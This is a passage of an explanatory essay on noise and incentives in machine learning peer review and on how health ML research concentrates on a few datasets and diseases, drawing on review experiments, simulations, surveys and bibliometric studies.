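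The second experiment covered a much larger conference than the first but found almost the same overlap, 49% against 50%, so growth up to 2021 had not made decisions noticeably more arbitrary. Submissions have since more than tripled. The 2025 NeurIPS chairs name several new sources of noise, though they do not estimate how much these add: more first-time area chairs, reviewers working outside their specialities, and reviewers who raised their scores just to end an argument with authors but remained critical in private.

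Researchers have since directly tested one possible source, AI assistance. For ICML 2026, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned papers and reviewers to one of two rules. One banned large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text. Reviewers accepted 27.0% of papers under the ban and 26.5% under the looser rule, and average scores were nearly identical. But in a survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted to using one in a way that rule forbade. The experiment therefore shows that the choice of rule made little difference to scores or acceptance rates, but not that AI use itself has no effect.

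The duplicate-review experiments measure whether reviewers agree, but reviewers can agree because they share a bias. Arbuzov and colleagues illustrate this in their simulation of the review process by adding an effect of presentation, such as fluent prose and polished figures, that sways every reviewer in the same direction. The two lists of accepted papers then overlap more, at 56% instead of about 50%, but good papers just below the very best get in less often, 66% of the time instead of 75%. The size of the effect is assumed rather than measured, so the direction of these changes matters more than the amounts. This bears on the complaint about new methods because a shared taste for new algorithms would also make reviewers look consistent.

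### What another submission is worth

The same simulation, without the presentation effect, makes it possible to put a price on volume. Each paper has a *quality*, which here means whatever all readers' judgements of it have in common, drawn from a standard bell curve. Each review equals that quality plus a random error with a variance of 2.45. The conference averages three reviews per paper and accepts the top 24.5%. Arbuzov and colleagues chose the error so that two independent sets of three reviews would have a correlation of

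1 / (1 + 2.45 / 3) = 0.55

which is the correlation between the two committees' scores in 2014. As a check, two simulated committees share 50.5% of their accepted papers, very close to what NeurIPS observed.

The table gives the chance that the simulated conference accepts a paper, and the number of such papers an author would need to submit to expect one acceptance.

| True rank of the paper | Chance of acceptance | Submissions per expected acceptance |
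|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5% | 98% | 1.0 |
| Top 3–10% | 74% | 1.4 |
| Top 10–25% | 51% | 2.0 |
| Bottom half | 5% | 20 |

An author who submits ten different papers from the bottom half has a chance of at least one acceptance of

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

or 40%. This assumes that the ten decisions are independent, as they would be if each paper drew its own reviewers. Sending one paper to ten conferences in turn is a slightly worse bet. The 5% is an average over papers with very different prospects: in this model a paper of exactly median quality has about a 15% chance each time, and one at the tenth percentile has less than 1%. Most of the hopeless papers stay hopeless however often their authors resubmit them, and the average chance over ten attempts comes to about 35%.

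For someone who writes papers by hand, producing twenty weak papers for one expected acceptance is far more work than writing one good paper with a 74% chance. Noise in peer review makes quantity more worthwhile for papers much nearer the acceptance threshold. A paper in the top 10–25% is about two-thirds as likely to be accepted as one in the top 3–10%. If it takes less than two-thirds of the time to write, an author can expect more acceptances by writing more papers of the lower quality.

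Noise in reviewing also gives authors a reason to keep improving a paper that is already good enough to accept, an effect that accounts of the "reviewing lottery" tend to omit. If reviewers never made mistakes, a paper at the 20th percentile from the top would be as safe as one at the 5th, and an author who cared only about acceptance would stop improving her work once it cleared the line. Because reviewers do make mistakes, further improvement raises the chance of acceptance, but submitting again does too, with less work. Two attempts with a paper in the top 10–25% give about a 75% chance of acceptance, the same as one attempt with a paper in the next band up. The student with the pneumothorax model can spend three months testing it on another hospital's patients, or she can reformat the paper and wait for the next deadline, with about the same benefit to her acceptance record.

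Resubmitting a paper is little work for the researcher because the burden falls on reviewers. Arbuzov and colleagues assume that a review takes two hours. At three reviews per paper, that comes to six hours per paper and about 184,000 hours for NeurIPS 2026, three-quarters of them spent on papers that the conference rejected. By the same estimate, reviewers spend about 120 hours for each bottom-half paper accepted, since 19 others are rejected for each one that gets in.

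Twenty weak papers were never worth writing when each took months, but they might be if AI tools let an author write each one in an afternoon. Some authors already seem to be submitting more papers to raise their chances of acceptance. ICLR (2025) said it was aware of possible cases of authors submitting several slightly different versions of one paper to its 2026 conference. *AAAI-26 Dual Submissions* (Wagstaff, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) calls undisclosed simultaneous submission of near-identical papers a growing problem for the AAAI Conference, another large AI meeting. Such copies may do even better than the simulation suggests, because an author can copy a fairly good paper as easily as a bad one.

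Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's 2026 authors submitted more than 20 papers, though, and submitting that many does not look very efficient. Many of these authors had acceptance rates well below the conference average, and none had more than 20 papers accepted. But an author with a low acceptance rate can still have more papers accepted than a careful colleague, and a committee that counts papers sees only the acceptances. ICLR's summary does not show how many papers these authors had accepted, or how many they would have had accepted if they had written fewer.

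### Whether reviewers reward new methods

The conferences' written guidelines don't require new methods. For General papers, the category that covers most submissions, NeurIPS tells reviewers to look for new tasks, measures and ways of framing a problem, as well as new methods. Its guidelines call insights from evaluating existing methods "equally valuable". ICML puts more weight on methods in its main track, where the stated emphasis, as Kim and colleagues summarise it, is on novel methods, empirical findings and theoretical advances.

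A hospital validation study could fare well or badly depending on how reviewers read such rules. Suppose the student tests a published pneumothorax model on patients at a second hospital and finds that it fails. As a General paper, her study is an evaluation of an existing method and could score well. NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but the finding must be surprising and contradict a common belief, and a failed experiment without deeper analysis is not enough. Earlier studies have already found similar drops in performance, so a reviewer could fairly call her result unoriginal, even though it would be useful to hospitals considering buying the model.

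*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel research proposals. The researchers ran a competition for medical research grants at a leading university and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, which produced 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier papers. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. The researchers argue that people find unfamiliar ideas hard to judge, and that neither pattern looks like random error or self-interest.

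The randomisation supports the finding about expertise more firmly than the one about novelty. When a specialist and an outsider read the same proposal, the difference in their scores has to come from the readers. The novelty finding compares different proposals, and the novel ones may have been weaker in ways the analysis did not capture. Grant proposals also lack the results that could persuade a sceptical reviewer of a conference paper.

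Novelty seems to help finished papers get accepted. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 27,000 manuscripts submitted to 49 journals in biology and physics. It treated a manuscript as novel if its reference list combined journals that are rarely cited together. Journals accepted the most novel fifth more often than the least novel fifth, by 6.5 percentage points. Manuscripts that relied mostly on conventional combinations also did better, by 16 points. Novelty was not randomly assigned, but together the two results suggest that journals favor papers that add something new to a mostly conventional base.

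Many machine learning papers present a new variant of a familiar method. A student might add a component to a well-known image model and raise its score on MIMIC-CXR. A reviewer can place this work at once, because the dataset, the competing models and the score are all known. Or she might propose that researchers rank pneumothorax models by how much sooner patients get treatment, instead of by accuracy. There is no table of earlier results to compare this with, and a reviewer trained in machine learning may not know whether the measure makes clinical sense. Both papers are novel, but only the second is novel in the way that the evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' study seem to have disliked. Their result therefore does not rebut the complaint that reviewers favour new algorithms. Reviewers could do that and also mark down new questions, which would be the worst combination for health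 applications.

Neither study covered machine learning conferences, so this remains a conjecture about them. ICLR's public reviews are the natural place to test it, but a correlation between new methods and high scores would be hard to interpret. Groups with more money and experience may produce both the new methods and the better experiments, and researchers who expect reviewers to dislike validation studies may submit only the unusually good ones. A more convincing test would be an experiment that gives reviewers two versions of the same clinical study, identical except that one describes the model as new and the other describes it as an existing one.

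The ICLR 2027 chairs give a reason to expect some preference for novelty, whatever the guidelines say. They write that reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and whether its finding is "new, unexpected, and important". They call the first question mostly objective but sometimes a huge amount of work to settle, and the second "entirely subjective". A reviewer with many papers and a deadline can form an opinion about novelty from the introduction, and spends less time checking correctness. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which researchers planted a flaw and only one of 79 human reviews identified it. In a medical paper, the flaw might be data leakage, where information from the test patients reaches the model during training and inflates its score. The paper names its new component and shows it in a diagram, but finding the leak may require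 going through the code and noticing that X-rays of the same patient are in both the training and the test images.

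## What researchers write and say about their priorities

Conference records don't establish whether reviewers prefer new methods to useful ones, but papers contain indirect evidence, because authors stress the merits they expect reviewers to value. Researchers have also described, in essays and interviews, how their colleagues treat applied work.

### What authors put in their papers

*Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), by Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reviews 152 papers from the 2011 ICML conference. Of these, 148 reported experiments, and 34 of the 148 (23%) tested their methods only on synthetic (program-generated) data or on standard datasets from an archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI). Only one of the 148 interpreted its results in the context of the field that the data came from.

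Researchers had competed for years to build the best classifier for the irises and mushrooms in the UCI archive, and Wagstaff could see no effect on botany or mycology. An accuracy of 80% might be enough for sorting irises, but someone deciding whether to eat a mushroom probably wants 99% or better. She gives a better example of a group that worked with doctors to detect when a fetus is short of oxygen during labour. Their system could have caught half the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%. An obstetrician can judge whether those figures would be useful, which nobody could do with an average accuracy over a dozen unrelated datasets.

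Wagstaff blames the way the field rewards work. A project that changes anything outside machine learning starts with finding a problem and collecting data, and ends with interpreting the results and persuading people to use them. Researchers could usually publish only the steps in between, choosing and testing an algorithm, because reviewers often took a "machine learning contribution" to mean a new algorithm or theoretical analysis. Her count fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. She also gives a second reason, that hardly any of the researchers who used these datasets knew the science behind them. Researchers who can't interpret their results will leave the interpretation out even if reviewers would welcome it.

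Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read fewer papers much more closely for *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2021). They chose the 100 most cited papers from NeurIPS and ICML in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each, more than 3,500 sentences in all, and marked every quality that its authors presented as desirable. They began with a list of ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature and added other values as they found them. They also graded how well each paper connected its project to a need in society.

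Authors presented performance as a merit in 96% of the papers, the ability to generalise in 89%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%. In 68% they mentioned no societal need. In another 17% they named one without explaining its connection to their work, in 11% they explained the connection to some extent, and in 4% they argued for it rigorously. Authors mentioned real-world uses mostly in the introduction and rarely came back to them.

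The grades for societal need are more reliable than the counts of values. Pairs of coders worked independently on 40% of the papers, and Birhane and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 for societal need but only 0.45 for which values a paper contained. The criteria for novelty were also loose, since a phrase such as "we propose" could count as claiming it. Almost anyone who introduces a method reports how well it performs, so the 96% figure doesn't mean that authors care more about performance than about usefulness.

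The kind of novelty is more informative than the percentage. Most authors stressed a new method or theoretical result, and very few stressed the use of an existing method in a new domain. A student who tests a published pneumothorax model at a second hospital would be in that small group. But the sample consists of the most cited papers, which favors general methods because researchers in every area can cite them, while a chest X-ray study interests mainly people who work on chest X-rays. Birhane and colleagues chose these papers to study what the field admires, so their percentages don't describe the typical conference paper, let alone the typical paper on health.

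The share of these papers with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% in 2018–19. Company researchers don't need tenure, so academic promotion can't fully explain what the papers emphasise, although companies also consider publication records when they hire.

### Newer papers

Nobody seems to have repeated this hand coding for papers from 2024 to 2026. The closest study is an automated one by Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, which covers 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. Two researchers labelled 1,032 sentences for ten values, and the team then built word lists to label the rest. Computer vision researchers stressed performance, generalisability and novelty. Researchers in computational biology and other interdisciplinary fields mentioned novelty less often, and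 openness more often, than those in traditional areas of computer science. This suggests that the emphasis on novelty varies with the community a researcher writes for, even within computing.

In AI-related fields, seven of the ten values became more common in abstracts over the decade. Priorities can't all rise relative to one another, so the change probably reflects researchers advertising more merits per abstract. Word lists also miss values that researchers express more subtly than in stock phrases, as Birhane and colleagues had already shown on their own sample.

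Repeating the analysis on newer papers would also produce results that are harder to interpret. Smith, Amershi and colleagues (2022) note in *REAL ML* that NeurIPS introduced broader impact statements in 2020 and a checklist in 2021 that encouraged authors to discuss limitations. Authors probably write about society more often now, but a paragraph written to satisfy a conference rule is weak evidence of why they chose the project. Evaluation practices may have changed less. According to *Dead Zone of Accountability* (2025), authors in the application tracks of NeurIPS, ICML and similar conferences still tend to rely exclusively on standard benchmarks. Like Wagstaff thirteen years earlier, it names the Innovative Applications of Artificial Intelligence conference, where authors report on systems in use, as an exception.

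### Should a methods conference publish applications?

Neil Lawrence, who later helped run the 2014 NeurIPS reviewing experiment, heard Wagstaff's talk at ICML and replied within days in a blog post, *Machine Learning as Engine Design* (2012). He spent much of his time on computational biology and admitted to feeling "a little peeved". He wrote that only a minority of papers fitted her description, and he suspected that reviewers rightly rejected many more. He was not surprised that 23% of the papers at a mainly methodological conference used only simulated or UCI data. He called the simple UCI-style classification she criticised "yesterday's problem" and said he had attended no talks on it. Just before her talk, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, had presented hardware for analysing video in real time, but Wagstaff brought up the league table he kept for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten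 digits.

Lawrence's main argument compares a learning algorithm, which converts data into knowledge that people can act on, to an engine, which converts heat into motion. Engineers measure an engine's power on a test rig. The result doesn't show how a family car with that engine will drive, but it is still informative, and he saw MNIST as the same sort of test. Engineers may also build a demonstrator, a working machine that shows what a component can do. His own group did something similar by releasing its methods as software, some of it through Bioconductor, a collection of tools for biologists. But designers often already understand which qualities matter (for algorithms, he listed speed, accuracy and storage) and don't need a demonstrator.

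On this view, criticising ICML for its lack of applications is like shouting at the staff of an engine laboratory for not producing finished cars. The laboratory succeeds if people want its engines, and demand for machine learning methods was "high and sustained". Lawrence agreed that researchers could explain their methods better. But he argued that the field was small, with about 700 people at its international conference, so users had to do some of the work of understanding the methods.

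Wagstaff's own figures partly support Lawrence, because 114 of the 148 papers with experiments used at least some data that was neither synthetic nor from UCI. Some general methods have also reached the clinic after other people adapted them, as one would expect from a division of labour. However, Lawrence responded to the 23% figure but not to the finding about one paper in 148. As a minimum, Wagstaff asked for little more than an explanation of what an extra point of accuracy would mean to a doctor, which is a much smaller job than building the finished application.

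A benchmark is useful only if it measures something that matters in practice. A pneumothorax model can score well by spotting chest drains, which are used to treat the condition, and the benchmark would rank it above a model that finds more of the untreated cases. Rolnick, Aspuru-Guzik and colleagues write in *Application-Driven Innovation in Machine Learning* (2024) that in many problems with satellite images, a random forest, an older and simpler method, works better than highly regarded vision models. They also point out that useful methods can come from applied work. U-Net, a network designed for outlining structures in biomedical images, first appeared outside the main machine learning venues and became a foundation for much later research.

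Once a method exists, someone has to apply it to a real problem. Wagstaff repeats a saying that machine learning solutions come "packaged in a Ph.D.", because outsiders who tried to apply the methods often failed to phrase the problem properly or choose suitable inputs. She thought that simpler and more robust tools would help, and building them is the kind of methods research Lawrence defends. A coding agent can now write and tune a model in hours, but finding out whether a hospital misses cases of pneumothorax still takes people with access to its wards and records. Lawrence's point about the field's size has held up least well, since the field has grown enough to spare some people to work with users.

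Lawrence's defence justifies ICML's programme better than it justifies hiring based on ICML papers, which he didn't discuss. A methods conference can reasonably publish methods. But a car company pays people to install engines as well as design them, while a computing department that counts ICML papers mostly rewards people who design methods. Lawrence's own group designed methods and turned them into tools for biologists, but it is harder for a doctoral student to do both before her funding runs out.

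### Experiences of reviewing and hiring

Hannah Kerner developed methods at the University of Maryland for monitoring crops from satellite images. A NeurIPS reviewer once praised her problem as original and highly motivating but objected that "it is an application and the significance seems limited for the machine-learning community". She writes in *Too many AI researchers think real-world problems are not relevant* that she had seen this objection many times and had heard similar stories from many others.

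The review is more direct evidence than most of what critics cite, because it gives the reviewer's reason in their own words. It is still one sentence about one paper, and a reviewer for a machine learning conference may fairly ask what other machine learning researchers would learn from the paper. Kerner replies in the full essay, also published in Spanish as *La comunidad de la IA se ha olvidado de los problemas* (2020). She suspects that reviewers think applied researchers merely run existing methods, when adapting a method to a real problem can take a lot of algorithmic and engineering work. Researchers who don't know this may also choose the wrong goal. Most studies of echocardiograms (ultrasound scans of the heart) try to predict a disease better than doctors do. According to Kerner, a model that recognised *normal* heart function would save cardiologists more time by identifying the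 patients who don't need to see one.

Rolnick and colleagues describe four reviewer objections that they consider familiar to anyone who has submitted applied work. A hospital project could easily face all four at once. Reviewers ask for results on standard benchmarks even when those have little to do with the problem. They call the work too narrow, sometimes dismissing a whole field such as healthcare as a niche. They find the method too simple, although simplicity may be what makes it usable. They also doubt that the method is new, reasoning that if it worked so well "then someone must have done it before".

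The paper is an argument by eleven experienced researchers, including Kerner, and has no survey data. It concedes that some applied papers are too narrow for ICML and belong in a journal of the field concerned, and that applied researchers often write for the wrong audience. Rolnick and colleagues also think the conferences' guidelines are reasonable, but that reviewers interpret them according to the habits of methods research. That would explain why authors keep reporting that originality requires a new method even though NeurIPS tells reviewers that it doesn't.

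In *Beyond Algorithms*, Anastasio (2026) gives a reason for such habits in medical imaging that doesn't assume hostility to applications. He separates *algorithmic* innovation, which improves performance on a fixed problem, from *conceptual* innovation, which changes the problem or the measure of success. For example, researchers usually score a program that outlines tumours by how well its outline overlaps with an expert's. But only some errors in an outline affect treatment, so a score based on those effects could rank the programs differently. Reviewers have no earlier results to help them judge a new score, so its reception is harder to predict, and Anastasio thinks this makes such work riskier for people early in their careers.

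Conceptual work also gets credit late, because a successful idea becomes standard practice and later authors stop citing its source. Anastasio adds that junior researchers look to industry, where employers value skill in building models. His article is one researcher's view and contains no data on careers. He grants that ordinary benchmark work can be useful when the benchmark closely matches the clinical decision, as in screening or triage, where software flags urgent scans for a radiologist to read first.

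Accounts of hiring are similar. Rolnick and colleagues write that applied researchers may have fewer papers because they spend months understanding a problem and preparing data. They add that many senior people in the area turned to applications only after getting jobs based on other work. If that is common, a young researcher can't conclude that hospital projects lead to professorships just because some professors work on them. Participants at a workshop during NeurIPS 2019 complained more generally about the reliance on paper counts. Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues (2020) write in *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* that it leads people to submit incomplete papers. They also describe a culture of "crushing the benchmark", in which a paper has to be both novel and state of the art. The participants had chosen to attend a workshop about the field's shortcomings, so they were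 unlikely to be representative of NeurIPS attendees.

### Who does the data work

The largest body of testimony comes from Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), all at Google, who interviewed 53 people for *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. The interviewees built AI systems for uses where mistakes could hurt people, and 19 of them worked on health. They were based in or worked mainly on projects in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes and covered where the data came from, what went wrong with it and what the interviewees were rewarded for.

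The title is a remark by an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Interviewees said that models brought prestige and that machine learning publications made people competitive for jobs, while improvements to data were hard to track and earned little recognition. Their situation closely resembles that of Holmstrom and Milgrom's employee, who has one measured task and one unmeasured task. Interviewees also described the consequences of neglecting data. Models trained on clean images to detect eye disease failed in use because of specks of dust. Another interviewee warned that a drop of oil or water on a lens could make a model mistake a blurred image for cancer.

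Sambasivan and colleagues call such a chain of delayed harm from bad data a *data cascade*, and 92% of their interviewees had experienced at least one. They also sorted the cascades by cause, which helps us judge how much incentives are to blame.

| Source of the data problem | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| Conditions in the real world that differed from the training data | 54.7% |
| Too little expertise in the field of application | 43.4% |
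| Conflicting rewards | 32.1% |
| Poor documentation between organisations | 20.8% |

The category of conflicting rewards covers more than academic publishing, since it includes partners who collected data without understanding how developers would use it. It applied to 8 of the 14 interviewees working in East and West Africa but only 2 of the 16 in the United States. Only 9 of all 53 interviewees worked in academia, and many of the pressures the whole group described came from clients, investors and deadlines. Pressure to publish was therefore one of several causes in these interviews, and apparently not the most common.

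Training is another factor. Interviewees said their courses had used small, tidy datasets and taught them little about collecting data, and Sambasivan and colleagues trace some of the data cascades to this. Rolnick and colleagues make a similar complaint about courses that present algorithms as a series of improvements in accuracy and teach little about how people would use them. A student who never learned to check X-rays for chest drains may miss them even when she has enough time to look.

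### How far testimony can be trusted

Researchers can reliably report what they think their field rewards, and that belief can shape the field even if it is wrong. A student who hears that reviewers reject validation studies will probably add a new component to her model and submit that instead. Conferences then receive few validation studies, reviewers stay unfamiliar with them, and nobody learns whether a good one would have been accepted. Smith and colleagues, who worked with 30 researchers on a tool for describing a study's limitations, found signs of a similar fear, as researchers saw a stigma in admitting weaknesses. So if a medical paper doesn't mention its narrow range of patients, its authors may still have known about the problem.

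Researchers describing their own experiences are less reliable about how common those experiences are or what caused them. For example, an author whose paper a reviewer called an application doesn't know whether the reviewer would have accepted a better application, and she has an obvious motive to believe the reviewer wouldn't have.

The researchers who complain aren't a random sample. Smith and colleagues recruited most of their participants through Twitter and acknowledge that those who responded may already have been more interested in the subject. Researchers who are content with the conferences have little reason to write an essay about them. There are no accounts from the reviewers whom Kerner and Rolnick criticise, or from the researchers who left the field because applied work didn't earn them a position. Most of the critics don't work on health. Kerner studied crops, and Rolnick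 and colleagues include several people known for work on climate and conservation.

These researchers' accounts are also not independent. Kerner quotes Wagstaff, Rolnick and colleagues cite Birhane, and the papers by Sodhani, Rolnick and Anastasio all draw on a 2018 critique of machine learning scholarship by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt. Participants in the 2024 ML4H roundtable made much the same complaint. The researchers may well agree because they have all seen the same problems, but they have also been reading one another for more than a decade.

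A survey of health researchers could show how common the experience is if it started from a complete list, such as everyone who published a machine learning paper on patient data in a given year. None of the testimony here comes from such a survey. The response rate would matter more than the number of replies. Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers answer and 70 of them say that conference incentives steered them away from clinical work. The true share could be anywhere from 7%, if none of the other 900 would say the same, to 97%, if all of them would. Hill and Stein's survey had a response rate this low. Asking researchers which projects they dropped, and why, would also be more informative than asking whether they approve of the incentives.

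For now, the text of papers is the better check on testimony, because it doesn't depend on anyone's memory or grievances. The two sources match most closely on what authors leave out. Interviewees and essayists say that nobody gets credit for connecting a result to its use. Wagstaff found one paper in 148 whose authors had interpreted their results for the field concerned, and Birhane and colleagues found four in 100 whose authors had rigorously connected their work to a need in society. The sources also match in showing that the novelty authors advertise is mostly technical. The complaint about the volume of papers can't be checked this way, because a paper's text doesn't show how many others its author was writing at the same time.

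## Which health problems and datasets get studied

If careers depend on a steady output of papers, researchers can be expected to favor diseases for which data already exist. Counting the topics and datasets studied tests this without relying on researchers' accounts of their motives. The counts show fairly clearly that medical machine learning concentrates on problems with available data, but they don't show how much of this is due to career pressure.

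### Lung cancer and breast cancer

To compare research on two cancers, Varoquaux and Cheplygina calculated the shares of papers on lung imaging and breast imaging in both general oncology and the AI literature. In oncology, both shares stayed roughly level over the years. In the AI literature, the lung share rose substantially from about 2016, while the breast share stayed roughly level.

Public competitions made lung scans easy to get, because their organisers release a dataset and rank the programs that entrants submit. Several lung competitions ran on Kaggle, a website for such contests, and Varoquaux and Cheplygina suspect that these contributed to the rise in research on lung scans. They knew of only one competition on mammograms (breast X-rays).

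Oncology serves as a comparison group. If lung cancer had become more common or more treatable, oncologists would probably have written more about it too. The share of their papers on lung cancer did not change, so the cause was probably specific to AI, and the supply of data is a good candidate. But other things could have changed at the same time. For example, growing interest in screening smokers with CT scans would create demand for software that finds small nodules without much affecting how often oncologists write about lung cancer. Sourget, Akkoç and colleagues (2024), in *[Citation needed] Data usage and citation practices in medical imaging conferences*, date the main Kaggle lung cancer contest to early 2017, so if the rise began in 2016, that contest can't have started it, although earlier public lung data might have.

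Even if the competitions did cause the rise, they didn't necessarily harm breast cancer research, which kept its share of a growing literature. Researchers who wanted to work on breast cancer also had trouble obtaining data. The ML4H roundtable on interdisciplinary research, as Adibi and colleagues summarise it, used digital mammography as its example of this problem, because a team needs clinical partners and a lot of time to curate and anonymise the images. A better test would follow many diseases and check whether papers on each increase after a dataset's release but not before it.

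### A few datasets used many times

The same concentration exists in machine learning generally. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning papers and the datasets they use. They grouped papers by task, such as face recognition or translation, and measured how unevenly each group used its datasets between 2015 and 2020. Their measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

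Gini = average gap in use between two datasets / (2 × average use per dataset)

The Gini coefficient is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a Gini coefficient of 0.60. A task with five datasets would reach that figure if researchers used one of them 68 times and the other four 8 times each. After adjusting for the size and age of the tasks, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 in five years. In the five-dataset example, the same rise would take the most-used dataset from 59 uses in 100 to 68.

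A shortage of datasets doesn't explain this. In the median task, 62.5% of the datasets in use had been created for that task, yet about 58% of the papers used data borrowed from another task. Twelve institutions, mostly Western universities and companies, had produced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that shared benchmarks require some concentration. *DataFinder* (2023) found a similar pattern in a separate collection of papers. In every field it examined, more than half of the papers with public data used at least one of the field's five most popular datasets.

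Sourget and colleagues looked for 20 public medical datasets in 4,791 papers from two medical imaging conferences between 2013 and 2023. The most popular by far was BRATS, a set of brain tumour scans. Use of CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays from Stanford, grew strongly, while PadChest, a Spanish set released at about the same time, hardly appeared. Sourget and colleagues suggest that updates or an associated competition might explain the difference. Availability alone can't explain it, because both sets are public.

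They also report that researchers still test new algorithms on outlining the heart's ventricles, though the task has less practical value now. Competitions have produced highly accurate programs for it, and hospitals can buy software for the job. This fits the idea that authors choose a dataset because it allows comparison with earlier papers. The count will have missed some uses of datasets, because the team chose the 20 datasets by hand and, for nearly half of the papers, had to search the abstract instead of the full text.

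### Intensive care records and single-source studies

Outside imaging, the best-known health dataset is MIMIC, a collection of anonymised intensive care records from one hospital in Boston, which also supplied the chest X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. In the systematic review *Use of machine learning to analyse routinely collected intensive care unit data*, 63 of 258 studies used MIMIC. That is about a quarter, a large share for one hospital.

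Researchers who adopt a ready-made benchmark rely more heavily on a single dataset. *Evaluating Progress on Machine Learning for Longitudinal Electronic Healthcare Data* (2020) examined 210 models linked to a popular MIMIC benchmark and found that 172 used its default data unchanged. Only 20 used data from outside MIMIC.

The choice of dataset also limits the choice of problem. *Research Topics and Trends in MIMIC‐IV* analysed 1,150 articles about a recent version of the database. Nearly half had "mortality" in the title, and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, was among the most common keywords. Both subjects are important, and intensive care records are suited to studying them. But these records contain little about preventing illness or managing it at home, so researchers who start with MIMIC are unlikely to study either.

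*Trends and Focus of Machine Learning Applications for Health Research* (Beaulieu-Jones, Finlayson and colleagues, 2019) reviews all 166 papers accepted at the 2018 ML4H workshop, which several of its authors had helped to organise. Twenty-eight of the papers drew their data from MIMIC, the related American intensive care database eICU, or a collection of data on Alzheimer's disease. Only 20 papers used more than one source of data, and only nine tested a model on an outside dataset. About a quarter addressed no particular condition and offered general improvements in method.

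*Reproducibility in machine learning for health research* (McDermott, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is the widest comparison between health and other areas of machine learning. It covers 511 conference papers from 2017 to 2019 and records what data each one used and what its authors shared.

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used several datasets | 23% | 80% | 58% |
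| Used a public dataset | 55% | over 90% | over 90% |
| Released their code | 21% | 39% | 48% |
| Reported how much results varied | 44% | 21% | 32% |

An earlier version of the study, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues, 2019), found that 19% of a smaller sample of health papers used several datasets. All these papers appeared before 2020, and several large medical datasets have come out since, so the current figure may well be higher.

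The gap between health and computer vision is easy to overinterpret. A vision researcher can quickly download ten collections of photographs, and using several of them doesn't show that a method works for any particular purpose. A health study on one hospital's private records may be closer to a real clinical need than a study on three public benchmarks. By this count, health researchers depend on public data less than their colleagues do. Most health papers lack data from a second hospital, which external validation would require.

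### Disease burden and the countries that supply data

Counting the diseases that researchers study is easier than deciding which ones they should study. A simple yardstick is to divide a disease's share of papers by its share of deaths, and then compare the results. Cardiovascular disease kills roughly twice as many people worldwide as cancer does. At the 2018 ML4H workshop, 21 papers concerned cancer and 19 concerned cardiovascular conditions, so cancer received about

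(21 / 19) × 2 = 2.2

times as much attention per death. *Beyond high hopes*, a survey of 112 reviews and opinion pieces on machine learning in medical imaging from 2019 to 2021, allows the same calculation. It found 51 pieces on cancer and 39 on cardiology, which gives a ratio of 2.6. Only three were about stroke, one of the world's leading causes of death, and five about respiratory disease, although the period included the first year and a half of the COVID-19 pandemic.

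These ratios are crude because the samples are small and one consists of commentary. Death counts are also a poor guide to where predictions would help. Tumours show up on scans, which suits image analysis. A nurse can detect high blood pressure with a cuff, but the hard part is getting patients to take their tablets. A fairer measure would count the illness that better predictions could prevent, but that requires a judgement about each disease, and experts could reasonably disagree.

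Geography is similarly complicated, because researchers and patients can be in different countries. The 112 first authors in *Beyond high hopes* came from Europe (48), North America (38), Asia (23) and Australia (3), with none from Africa or South America. *Generative and Foundation-Based Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (Naidu, Naidu and Baskaradoss, 2026) counted 13,452 publications from 2017 to 2025, with China producing the most, followed by the United States, India and the United Kingdom. Neither count shows whose scans the researchers used, and a team in India may well train its model on chest X-rays from California.

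In *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) examined 341 public health papers based on the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), which covers residents of the United States. The primary author worked in China in 294 of them (86%), but in only 2 of the 25 published before 2021. The search was narrow, so NHANES papers in general may have a different mix of authors. The most likely reason these researchers studied another country's residents is that the data were available.

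### Formulaic papers from a national health survey

NHANES interviews and examines about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle and takes samples for laboratory tests. A recent cycle recorded more than 700 variables. Suchak and colleagues searched for papers that linked one of these variables to one health condition. They found about four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

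Most of these papers use the same method. They calculate whether people with more of one factor, such as vitamin C intake, are more or less likely to have a condition, such as depression, usually after adjusting for age, sex, smoking and education. The method suits diseases with one main cause, but depression has many overlapping causes. A person with low vitamin D may also be short of money and eat badly. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of NHANES in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and access to food. It also identifies three simpler papers that reported the link as real. Those three papers had about 30 citations in total, while the more careful analysis had two.

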